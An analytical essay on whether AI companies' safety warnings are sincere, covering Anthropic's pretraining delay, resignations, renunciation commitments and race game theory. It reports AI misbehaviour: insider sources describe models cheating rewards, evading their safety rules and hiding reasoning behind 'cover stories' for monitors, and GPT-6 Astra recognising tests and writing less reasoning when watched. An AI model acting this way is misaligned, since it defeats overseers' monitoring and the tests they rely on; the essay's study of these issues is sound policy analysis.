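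Anthropic kept releasing models after Amodei's September essay. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, though it restricted Mythos to vetted organisations. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, who heads product management for research, told CNBC, according to Freedom Bunker.

The largest measure Amodei announced on 30 November was a delay to pretraining, the first stage of building a new model. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, at least six weeks later, and may extend the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment (how well it follows human intentions and values), and that Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*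 (Mathur) adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 further employees to safety projects, had fixed over 18,000 security issues, and had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei said it would recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time (Slashdot, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws*, 2026).

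Anthropic also paused some general releases until it gets better at detecting misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause on the general release of new advanced models, while Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes one that covers only some frontier models. Either way, the pause has no fixed end, and its cost depends on which finished models Anthropic would otherwise be selling.

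The third measure is a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a newly trained frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. If the new model would speed up capabilities research by 20%, researchers who use the old one for two more weeks lose less than three days of work. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would mean losing 12 to 18 days of work on the same assumption. He presents the shorter wait as an experiment, and it delays too little work to reveal much about what Anthropic believes.

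The wait does address a weakness in decisions to withhold models from the public. A company can keep a model from customers and still use it to build the next one, so withholding it does not necessarily slow progress. In August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that it did not plan to sell but used "heavily", along with Mythos 5, for coding, other work by agents and producing data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Anthropic also said that it routinely trains exploratory models that it never intends to release.

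The pretraining delay also has a commercial explanation. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its October IPO filing, which described a delay of more than a month to protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft. Any company would want to protect an expensive model from theft, whether or not it thought the model could endanger humanity. But this motive can't fully explain why Anthropic moved staff to alignment or stopped some releases to prevent misuse.

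One commentator on the social network X called the announcement "PR alchemy", accusing Anthropic of missing its schedule by six weeks and presenting the delay as moral restraint. The October filing is partial evidence against this, because it disclosed the delay to investors five weeks before Amodei used the delay to support his proposals. It also warned them that training pauses could delay revenue and leave Anthropic behind competitors. The filing does not rule out that technical problems also held up the model.

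Even if Anthropic's leaders felt no fear themselves, the company would also have had reason to repair its reputation among people who worry about AI, because it recruits many of them. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with Anthropic. Days before Anthropic's listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that the company was not a safe AI laboratory. Nolan also mentions rumours that Anthropic had discovered how to break encryption. Anthropic has not confirmed them, and some experts doubted them.

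### What six weeks might cost

Amodei called the delays to Anthropic's launches costly. Anthropic's published sales allow a rough estimate of what the six-week pretraining delay might cost, although the last three assumptions in the table are guesses.

| Quantity | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks of sales | Anthropic's October run rate of $81 billion a year | $9.3 billion |
| Extra sales from the new model | It would raise sales by 20% | $1.9 billion |
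| Profit on the extra sales | Half remains after the cost of running the model | $0.9 billion |
| Profit lost after catching up | Smaller-scale research recovers a third of the delay | $0.6 billion |

If the new model raised sales by only 10%, the loss would be $0.3 billion. If it raised them by 45%, as much as Anthropic's total sales grew in the third quarter, and the company made up none of the delay, the loss would be $2.1 billion. If sales have doubled by the time the model goes on sale in 2027, all these losses will double too. Anthropic can reduce the loss by using some of the idle computing power for customers or smaller experiments.

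Anthropic can easily afford the delay's estimated cost of $0.6 billion. It had $131 billion on hand, by thezvi's reading of the filing, and was worth $1.1 trillion at its IPO price. An insincere company would break even on the delay if its reputation for caution raised its value by 0.06%. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so the delay could have paid for itself even if other events caused nearly all of that rise. If this estimate is right, sincere and insincere companies would both have accepted the delay.

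The estimate leaves out customers who switch to a rival and never return. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue and that many of its large clients have no long-term contract. If those two customers were the same size and their combined share of sales was unchanged in October, losing one would reduce annual revenue by about $10 billion. A small increase in the chance of losing such a customer could therefore matter more than six weeks of delayed sales.

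Anthropic could also lose its position in the race by delaying. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, it would give up nearly half its lead. Its competitors kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and said that the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker. On 4 November, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a model that came within a point of GPT-6 Astra on another index.

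This makes it more likely that Anthropic made a real sacrifice, but only if it was ahead of or level with Google. A company that had fallen behind would have less to lose and more reason to ask everyone to slow down. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, at the doubled speed METR estimated, Anthropic would still advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as it had at its old pace.

Amodei has also defended the company's wider record. In October the policy researcher Nathan Calvin listed nine of Anthropic's actions, including $500 billion in computing deals and quiet changes to its safety commitments, that in his view showed it was trying to win the race to superintelligence. *I take responsibility* (Constantin 2026) reports that Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had lost the company money or its lead, among them withholding Mythos and turning away firms under Chinese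 control. Neither list is complete, because a company will leave out the times it chose revenue over caution and a critic will leave out the times it chose caution. thezvi concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced into its decisions in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

### Employees who leave

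An employee who resigns can lose much more, relative to their wealth, than a company that delays a model. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in September 2026, warning that AI could kill all humans. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) credits his resignation with drawing public attention to AI safety, and within days the heads of the largest companies were calling for slower development. On the day of Anthropic's listing, Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters.

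Coxon left before his equity had vested, NDTV reported in September. Employees' shares usually vest, or become theirs, over several years, and those who leave early lose the rest. The amount he gave up is not public. The average holding at Anthropic, about $44 million, is a poor guide because holdings vary widely and most of the total may already have vested. But he left shortly before a listing that the whole industry was expecting, so he probably gave up a lot of money.

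Coxon's sacrifice also comes closer than the companies' pauses to separating sincere speakers from insincere ones. Someone who really expects AI to kill everyone soon has less use for shares that pay out over several years, so they can give them up more easily. Coxon may have gained attention, the respect of people who share his fears, and perhaps future work as a campaigner, and he may have had private reasons to leave. But few of these would persuade someone who privately expected AI to go well to abandon a large stake in Anthropic.

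His resignation is therefore good evidence that he believed his warning, but weaker evidence that the warning is right. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and in a group that large someone may resign in alarm even if there is no serious danger. Suppose each employee has a 1 in 5,000 chance of resigning in alarm in a given year if AI is safe, and a 1 in 1,000 chance if it is dangerous. The chance of at least one such resignation that year is then about 65% if AI is safe and over 99% if it is dangerous. Someone who had put the chance of danger at 20% should raise it only to about 28% on learning that at least one employee had resigned in alarm. Several such resignations in a short time would be much stronger evidence, if the people who left had reached their views independently.

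A company can also make it more expensive for former staff to speak out. OpenAI's old exit agreements let it reclaim shares that former employees had already earned if they criticized the company, whether or not they had resigned in protest. Such a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. Anyone who spoke despite such terms therefore gave stronger evidence of sincerity, but the silence of others did not show that they had left without concerns.

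### Employees who stay

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Amodei on the day of the September essay and stayed at the company. He wrote that the speed of development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous They Can't Control* (2026). Agreeing with the chief executive posed no obvious risk to his job. His remedy would also give his field more time and probably more staff, and by November Anthropic was moving over 100 people to safety work.

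His statement is still useful, because he knows the work he says cannot keep up. Coxon's account of his motives is easier to believe, but he no longer sees what happens inside Anthropic, while people who stay can describe models trained after he left. The two kinds of testimony therefore support each other best when they agree about something specific, such as how often a safety method fails.

Keeping shares can make an employee's warning more or less credible. If Anthropic's shares fell by 1%, an employee with the average holding would lose about $440,000, so a warning that might frighten investors could be a real sacrifice. But one researcher's post rarely moves the price, and a warning that made Anthropic look unusually responsible could raise it. Staying at the company does not prove that an employee is insincere. They may believe that they can reduce the danger from inside, just as a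 company may believe that it does more good by competing than by closing. An employee who stays can still take a personal risk by signing a criticism that their employer rejects.

The employees in an Axios report of 24 November made such criticisms anonymously. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said many staff no longer believed their most capable internal models were safe to release. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some also feared that executives would put profits before safety.

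The sources gave two technical reasons. First, a model trained with rewards can learn to cheat when that earns more, and better models cheat more skilfully, sometimes by getting around their own safety rules. Second, researchers had tried to catch cheating by reading the reasoning that models write out as they work, but the sources said the most advanced internal models had begun to hide that reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

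The sources were anonymous, so they avoided most of the personal risk that would have made their warnings more credible. But they also could not have been seeking fame, and OpenAI's old exit agreements show why an honest employee might want to stay anonymous. Those who held Anthropic shares did have money at risk. The shares fell below their IPO price in early trading that day, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, but they had been falling since the listing, so the drop may have had nothing to do with the warnings.

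Two dozen people are also a small and probably unrepresentative sample. Even if they all worked at Anthropic, they would be about half a percent of its staff, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. Parekh suggests that if governments won't slow the industry down, alarm from inside it may be the next best way to do so. An employee who believes this has a motive to exaggerate, even without a financial incentive.

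Parekh also argues that insiders see a different technology from everyone else. In one research run at Anthropic, a model produced 31 million tokens in about 36 hours. A customer who used a $200-a-month subscription to its limit would get about 3 million in that time, from a weaker model. Insiders therefore know more about what is coming, and most of the public may not use such systems for a year or two. Outsiders have seen a little of what unreleased models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used one to produce a proposed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, and mathematicians are still debating what it achieved.

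The companies' replies did not dispel these fears. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even when that was costly. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said Americans deserved to hear directly from the worried employees. Congress could ask named witnesses which models had hidden their reasoning, in which tests and how often, and then ask the companies about the answers.

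## The argument that companies should name the advances they would give up

On 30 November 2026, the day of Amodei's second essay and the OpenAI memo, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, describe the companies as begging for limits because they trust neither themselves nor each other, and suggest that perhaps people should believe them. Some critics want a company to say which profitable advance it would abandon, and under what conditions, before they believe it.

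### The demand and its premises

This demand has come in several forms. *AI companies commitments*, a forum post, argues that companies can make good commitments despite uncertainty about the risks by tying those commitments to warning signs. In a discussion of *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can), a commenter pointed out that one statement of reasons left out what would make the developers stop. After Amodei's November essay, thezvi asked him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined, a request thezvi credits to the blogger Scott Alexander.

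Put together, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A general warning is compatible with any conduct, so it can't show that a company is sincere.
2. If a company names a valuable advance and the condition for abandoning it, outsiders can catch the company breaking its word.
3. A company that sincerely fears a catastrophe already has such a condition in mind, so it could easily name one.
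4. A company's refusal to name one is therefore evidence that it is not sincere.

### Whether the premises hold

Most general warnings are compatible with almost anything a company might do. Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all" (quoted in The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, 2026). Anthropic could honour those words by stopping the work, slowing it, or carrying on as before with a few more safety staff. The principle that Hassabis endorsed is just as open to interpretation, because people will disagree about when humans have lost control. But some warnings rule out more. In November Amodei wrote that it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let AI models build their own successors without human involvement. If Anthropic did that next year, critics could quote him to show that it was ignoring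 its own chief executive's warning.

Anthropic's history shows how naming a condition lets outsiders expose a company that later abandons it. An early version of its safety framework committed it to pause scaling its models, or delay deploying them, whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Anthropic dropped that commitment in 2026. A campaign website, *Do not accept*, now shows the old promise crossed out, next to a summary of Anthropic's argument that pausing made no sense if rivals kept racing ahead.

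Embarrassment may be a weak penalty, though. *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an opinion article in The Business Times, says nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competition grew. If so many companies do this, moving a threshold hardly damages any one company's reputation.

Whether naming a condition separates sincere companies from insincere ones depends heavily on how likely outsiders are to notice a breach. Suppose an insincere company intends to build the advance whatever it says. Naming a condition gains it credibility worth 1 unit. There is an even chance that the condition will arise, and if outsiders then notice that the company has carried on, it loses 3 units. If they are certain to notice, its average loss is 1.5, which exceeds the gain, so it stays silent. If they would notice only half the time, the average loss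 is 0.75, and the company names the condition just as a sincere one would. In this example, outsiders need at least a two in three chance of noticing before they can learn anything from a named condition.

The claim that a sincere company already has a condition in mind is partly right. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes the best case for it, arguing that someone who admits humanity could realistically need to restrain AI in order to survive, but still rejects all restraint, is in effect planning to die if that need arises. So a company that believes its own warnings ought to be able to imagine circumstances in which it would stop. Amodei says he believes AI can be built safely, and adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

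But a company can be sure that it would stop in some circumstances without knowing which test result should make it stop. Its condition for stopping may also depend on its rivals' progress. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a strategy in which the companies most concerned about alignment keep building until the last safe moment, then stop together and use their lead, such as two months, for safety research. A company following this plan has a condition for stopping, but it changes every time a rival releases a better model. The premise is more plausible if it is only that a sincere company has thought about stopping and can explain some of its thinking.

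thezvi's question to Amodei asks for no more than that. Amodei has called a pause both infeasible and undesirable. He could say whether he would still oppose one that everybody joined without measuring anything or revealing any secrets, so there are fewer innocent reasons for not answering.

How much a refusal should count against a company depends on how often sincere companies would also refuse. Suppose a listener thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and that 60% of sincere companies and 90% of insincere ones would refuse to name a condition. A refusal then lowers the chance that the company is sincere from 50% to 40%, while naming a condition raises it to 80%. A company would therefore gain more credibility by naming a condition than it would lose by refusing. If outsiders removed the honest reasons for refusing, for example by offering a confidential way to disclose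 the condition, perhaps only 20% of sincere companies would still refuse, and a refusal would lower the chance of sincerity to about 18%.

### Six parts of a complete renunciation

Giving up an advance goes further than the temporary delays that companies announced in 2026. Older proposals contain most of what a complete renunciation needs. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that could provide advice for building and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer would release the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get that advice from it, and would store it only where terrorists were highly unlikely to obtain it. If the developer could not store the model that securely, it would not keep it, so it would probably have to pause development when the first warning signs appeared.

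*Coordinated Pausing* sets out a similar scheme for several companies. When a model fails a set of safety tests, the developer pauses some of its research, and other developers are notified and pause related work. They resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. In one version, a single auditor tests every company's models.

To judge whether a company is sincere, the public also needs to know what the company would lose, because an insincere company can easily give up something worthless. That makes six parts. The example in the table is hypothetical.

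| Part | What the company states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advance | The ability or use it would give up | A model that plans and runs the training of its own successor |
| Trigger | An event that somebody outside could observe | A large training run starts before any employee has reviewed its design |
| Action | What it will do | Delete the resulting model and stop using AI to design training runs |
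| Duration | How long this lasts and what would end it | Two years, and then until a regulator agrees to a restart |
| Who checks | Someone the company can't overrule | An embedded evaluator who reads the training logs and may publish a breach |
| Revenue forgone | An estimate of the loss | The sales it expects from finishing its next model three months sooner |

A company that didn't say what would make it stop could always say that the time had not come, and one that didn't say how long it would stop could pause for only a couple of days and claim to have kept its word.

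### The military uses that Anthropic refused

In early 2026 the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) wanted Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of its models. Anthropic would not allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval. By late February the department was close to taking one of two steps against the company, and thezvi thought, in *AI #157*, that either would badly damage national security. Anthropic still refused to allow the two uses.

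The government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can shut a company out of defence contracts, and ordered its products removed from government systems. In March Anthropic challenged both decisions in court as retaliation for protected speech. In *AI #159*, thezvi firmly sided with Anthropic. He thought Anthropic and the department could still reach a deal if the department cared more about the rest of the contract than about using Claude to monitor Americans and analyse their data. If he was right about what they were arguing over, Anthropic was refusing something its customer wanted.

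The cost of the refusal is harder to estimate. The value of the lost government work is unclear, and Anthropic's sales kept growing. Its annual recurring revenue rose from $19 billion at the end of February to $30 billion by early April, according to thezvi in *AI #163*. The refusal may have slowed that growth, or sped it up by attracting customers who approved. But the loss Anthropic expected when it refused matters more for judging its sincerity. In February it faced threats from the world's largest military buyer and could not have known that sales would rise by more than half within weeks.

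In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Amodei included this dispute in his list of costly decisions and acknowledged that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each one. For instance, a public stand against surveillance could help Anthropic recruit. But a company interested only in money could have protected its revenue more easily by signing.

The episode is good evidence that Anthropic will keep to a stated limit under pressure. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic's warnings of catastrophe are credible, because the company gave up two uses of its existing models and went on building stronger ones.

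### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model was at the Critical level for hacking if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model at the High level needed safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needed them during development, and OpenAI had to halt further development until the company had worked out which safeguards would meet the Critical standard.

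On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for hacking. Two days later it began releasing the model, starting with selected organisations. Before that, it had paused some training to strengthen its security. It reserved Astra's full hacking abilities for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a Critical model if the safeguards were good enough, so the timing alone doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its rules. But OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

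*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that judgment. Astra could detect about half the time that it was in a safety test, so its good behaviour there might not carry over to real use. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Their doubt was about whether Astra itself would misbehave. OpenAI could have prevented the public version from helping a criminal to hack and still released a model whose conduct nobody could predict.

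Naming the threshold in advance made OpenAI easier to hold to account, because outsiders knew when a model had reached it and could ask what the company did next. But OpenAI had promised only to add safeguards to models with Critical abilities, not to give up those models. Rodriguez notes that since 2025 the framework has also allowed for looser requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without such safeguards.

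### Full self-improvement and "we would stop"

Amodei's November essay treats recursive self-improvement as a range. At one end, companies have for years used models to write code for filtering data or to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other end, which he calls full recursive self-improvement, a model would build its successor and that successor would build the next, without human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. This is the advance he called dangerous and ill-advised, in a passage that the mathematician Häggström (2026) reproduces in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

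Giving up full self-improvement would be a serious sacrifice, because it would be enormously valuable to any company that could control it. In that passage, Amodei called it a bad idea for everyone and proposed a legal waiting period to keep companies away from it, but he did not say that Anthropic would give it up. He did promise that "we would stop", but only if Anthropic's own beliefs changed. Nobody outside can observe that, and the company would have strong financial reasons not to change its mind. thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic would notice that it could no longer build AI safely, or why it would then stop.

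Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, a measurable but small delay. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond Anthropic's control, and that nothing advances during each wait. The company would then gain 84 days, which he finds almost too inadequate for words, since it could instead abandon the project. On the same generous assumptions, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would gain 360 to 540 days.

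Amodei could come close to a renunciation by combining his two statements into a promise that Anthropic would stop when its models reached a stated point on the way to full self-improvement. One possible measure is the share of Anthropic's AI development work that Claude "leads" under human supervision, which Anthropic says is now 26%. The company could name a percentage, or a kind of work such as approving the design of a training run, at which it would stop handing more work to Claude. An outsider would need to measure this, because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

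### A limit on intelligence relative to people

Altman and Brockman propose in their memo that society set limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and that companies show they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which it calls the "closest approximation of model IQ".

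Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to the four words that actually come next. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. A model that predicts better has a lower perplexity.

This measure has some advantages as a trigger. Developers can calculate it during training, long before anyone decides whether to release the model, and an auditor with access could repeat the calculation. OpenAI also says it will publish its progress on the measure despite the competitive sensitivity, which would let outsiders track it.

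Measuring how well a model predicts text also has weaknesses. The result depends on the text and on how the model divides it into pieces, so companies would need to use the same hidden text and adjust for differences in how their models divide it. Training that rewards a model for completing tasks can make it a far better hacker without making it better at predicting text. A limit "relative to people" also needs a human score, but guessing the next word is a poor test of a person's intelligence.

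The memo proposes that the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing and why, but it gives no number. A company could apply that test now, and it might be hard to pass. A model that writes down less of its reasoning when it knows someone is reading, as Astra did, is hard to monitor. Altman and Brockman don't say whether such a model would pass.

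In a post that NDTV Profit reproduced, Altman fairly described the limit as a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. The memo presents shared standards as a way to avoid penalising the more cautious companies, so the proposal mainly covers what everyone should accept and includes little about what OpenAI would give up alone.

### How the four cases score

In the table, a part scores 1 if a company has stated it clearly, ½ if the company has stated only a partial or weak version, and 0 if it is missing. These scores are judgments, and someone else could reasonably change several of them by half a point.

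| Part | Refused military uses (Anthropic) | Critical hacking ability (OpenAI) | Full self-improvement (Anthropic) | Limit on intelligence (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | 1: two named uses | 1: advanced hacking | 1: AI that builds its successors alone | ½: AI too far beyond people |
| Trigger | 1: a customer asks for them | 1: test results | 0: a change in Anthropic's beliefs | ½: perplexity, but no number |
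| Action | 1: refuse | ½: add safeguards, then release | ½: "stop", without details | ½: hold back, under shared rules |
| Duration | ½: no end date | ½: until OpenAI is satisfied | 0: not stated | ½: until safeguards improve |
| Who checks | ½: the customer | ½: testers without a veto | 0: Anthropic itself | 0: nobody named |
| Revenue forgone | ½: contracts of unclear value | 0: sales delayed, not given up | 0: none so far | 0: none so far |
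| Total out of 6 | 4½ | 3½ | 1½ | 2 |

The military uses that Anthropic refused score highest, though even those refusals are only weakly checked. The government's anger confirmed that Anthropic had said no. But if Anthropic quietly gave in later, the government would have no reason to report it, because it wanted the surveillance.

The totals weight all six parts equally, which overrates OpenAI's threshold. A clear trigger is worth much less when the company that reaches it also judges its own response. The two November statements score lowest, and they deal most directly with loss of human control. Anthropic gave up the most over surveillance and weapons, where it knew exactly what its customer was asking for.

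### Triggers that are hard to measure or easy to get wrong

One objection is that companies can't measure dangerous abilities well enough to base promises on test results. Astra's awareness of testing illustrates the problem. Suppose a company promises to withdraw any model that misbehaves in more than 8% of trials. A model that misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does, will misbehave in only 5% of trials if it recognises half of them, so it will pass when it should have failed.

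However, companies already use such tests to decide when they need stronger protections. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Chris Painter, describes setting thresholds as one purpose of testing for dangerous abilities. A company that considers the tests good enough to justify a release can't easily dismiss them as too poor to justify stopping one. A company can also choose a trigger that depends on its own conduct, such as starting a training run without an employee's approval. Whether that happened is a matter of record, however well the model behaves in tests. A company could also promise to hold back any model whose testers can't say whether it is safe, a rule that would have stopped Astra's release.

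A company may also choose the wrong threshold. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes commitments people might have made in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things, or nearly done them, and the post argues that companies should therefore pause now. Someone else could conclude that the thresholds were too low, since models have deceived people in tests for some time without causing a catastrophe. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 in 2019 also proved exaggerated, and a company that had promised never to build anything stronger would have given up a great deal for little benefit.

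This is a good reason to let companies revise their thresholds, but they could do so before they know how a model has scored. A company might give a year's notice of any change, or need an outside body's consent, much as drug researchers register what they will measure before a trial begins. If a company changes a threshold in the week a model reaches it, the change looks like an excuse, even if the new threshold is better.

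### Rivals and renunciations that cost nothing

Companies could object that naming an advance in detail might show competitors what a laboratory can nearly do or is working on. The commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024 address a similar problem. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) quotes them as allowing companies to withhold details from the public if publishing would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, but saying that companies should still share those details with trusted actors such as their home governments. A company could likewise give an agency its exact trigger and tell the public only what kind of advance it covers. The public would then depend on the agency to announce a breach, and a government that wanted the company to keep racing might say nothing.

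Secrecy can't solve the other half of the problem, which is that a rival may take the business the company gives up. But because the company risks that loss, giving up an advance is evidence about whether it believes its own warnings.

A more serious worry is that companies will renounce advances they never planned to build. Suppose an advance would earn $10 billion in profit. A company with a 1% chance of ever building it gives up $100 million in expected profit by renouncing it, while a company with a 50% chance gives up $5 billion. Their announcements could be identical, but outsiders can partly tell the companies apart by looking at hiring, computing contracts, internal use and customer requests. By that standard, renouncing full self-improvement would be costly. Anthropic already uses Claude for a good part of its research, and OpenAI treats largely automated AI research as a goal and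 predicted it would arrive by March 2028, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*.

The last objection is that little changes if only one company abandons the technology. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"* (2025), on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if OpenAI shut down, another company or nation would build the same dangerous technology, and that OpenAI and Microsoft might well replace Altman if he tried to shut it down. It calls for a global halt in which AI companies have no vote.

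Alexander gives a different argument against demanding that companies stop alone and raise the alarm, a position he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"). He prefers a global pause but thinks it may well fail. The world would then depend, he argues, on the most safety-minded companies being in the lead when AI became most dangerous. If they had already stopped, they would have no lead to use for safety research and would miss the chance to do that research with the most capable models.

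His critics dispute that stopping must mean leaving the race for good. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a company stop its capabilities research on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume if its pause does not lead others to pause. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thezvi argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. Häggström goes further, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do.

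People can ask companies to name what they would give up without settling that dispute. A company can state today what would make it stop next year, and it can renounce one advance without closing. A renunciation can also reveal something about the company even if it leaves the danger unchanged. Anthropic's refusal may have done little to limit what the military could do with AI, because by March 2026 OpenAI had its own contract with the Department of War. But the refusal showed that Anthropic would defy a powerful customer to keep a limit it had named.

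## Promises to stop only if competitors stop

Companies often respond to demands that they stop by pointing to each other. They argue that a company that stopped alone would fall behind and barely reduce the danger, so it can sensibly promise to stop only if its competitors do too. The value of such a promise depends on what the company would want to do once its competitors had stopped.

### Two versions of the race

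Suppose two companies each choose whether to stop or to race. The tables show what each outcome is worth to one company, in made-up units. The other company faces the same choices. The company in the first table sees no serious danger and cares only about money.

| A company that sees no danger | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company stops | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 5 | 1 |

Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival stops, a company gets 5 by racing and 3 by stopping, and if the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by stopping. Two such companies will both race and get 1 each, although both would do better if they stopped together and got 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

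Now suppose the company fears a catastrophe and counts the danger as a loss of 3 whenever either company races. This lowers its payoff in every outcome except the one where both stop.

| A company that fears a catastrophe | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company stops | 3 | −3 |
| Company races | 2 | −2 |

This company prefers to stop if its rival stops, but races otherwise. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each side mainly needs to be sure that the other will stop.

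A company's promise to stop if its rival stops predicts its behavior only in the second table. The company in the first table would break the promise if its rival stopped, because continuing would get it 5 instead of 3. It would still make the promise, because the promise might persuade its rival to stop. So outsiders can't tell from the promise alone which table describes the company.

A heavy penalty for breaking the promise would make it more credible, but only if there were a fair chance that competitors would stop. Suppose stopping would cost an insincere company $20 billion, and there is a 5% chance that its competitors will stop. Even if the penalty forces the company to keep its word, the expected cost of the promise is only $1 billion. If the promise earns more than that in goodwill, the insincere company will make it too. If the chance were 50%, the expected cost would be $10 billion,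 and making the promise would be much stronger evidence of sincerity.

Two frightened companies may still fail to stop. In the second table, stopping is the better choice only if the rival has a more than 50% chance of stopping. If that chance is 40%, stopping is worth −0.6 on average and racing −0.4. If a company has four rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of stopping, the chance that all four will stop is only 41%.

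The second table also assumes that two racing companies are no more dangerous than one. If a second racer raised the loss from 3 to 5, racing against a rival would be worth −4, and the frightened company would do better to stop alone and get −3. So a company that calls stopping alone pointless is claiming that its own models add little to the danger its competitors' models would create anyway.

### How Anthropic's pledge to pause became conditional

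Anthropic's original pledge to pause when its safety procedures fell behind made no exception for cases where rivals kept going. In a footnote about how to measure a model's danger in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) ruled out comparisons with other developers' models. It wrote that if those models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy unilaterally and called the pledge to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

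The May 2025 version still said that Anthropic would restrict deployment and further scaling if it could not show that the required safeguards were in place. That month, the pledge led the company to activate a stricter set of safeguards, ASL-3, for the first time. But the company also eased the security part of that standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with lasting access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic reasoned that the dangers at this level came mainly from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and much less from theft.

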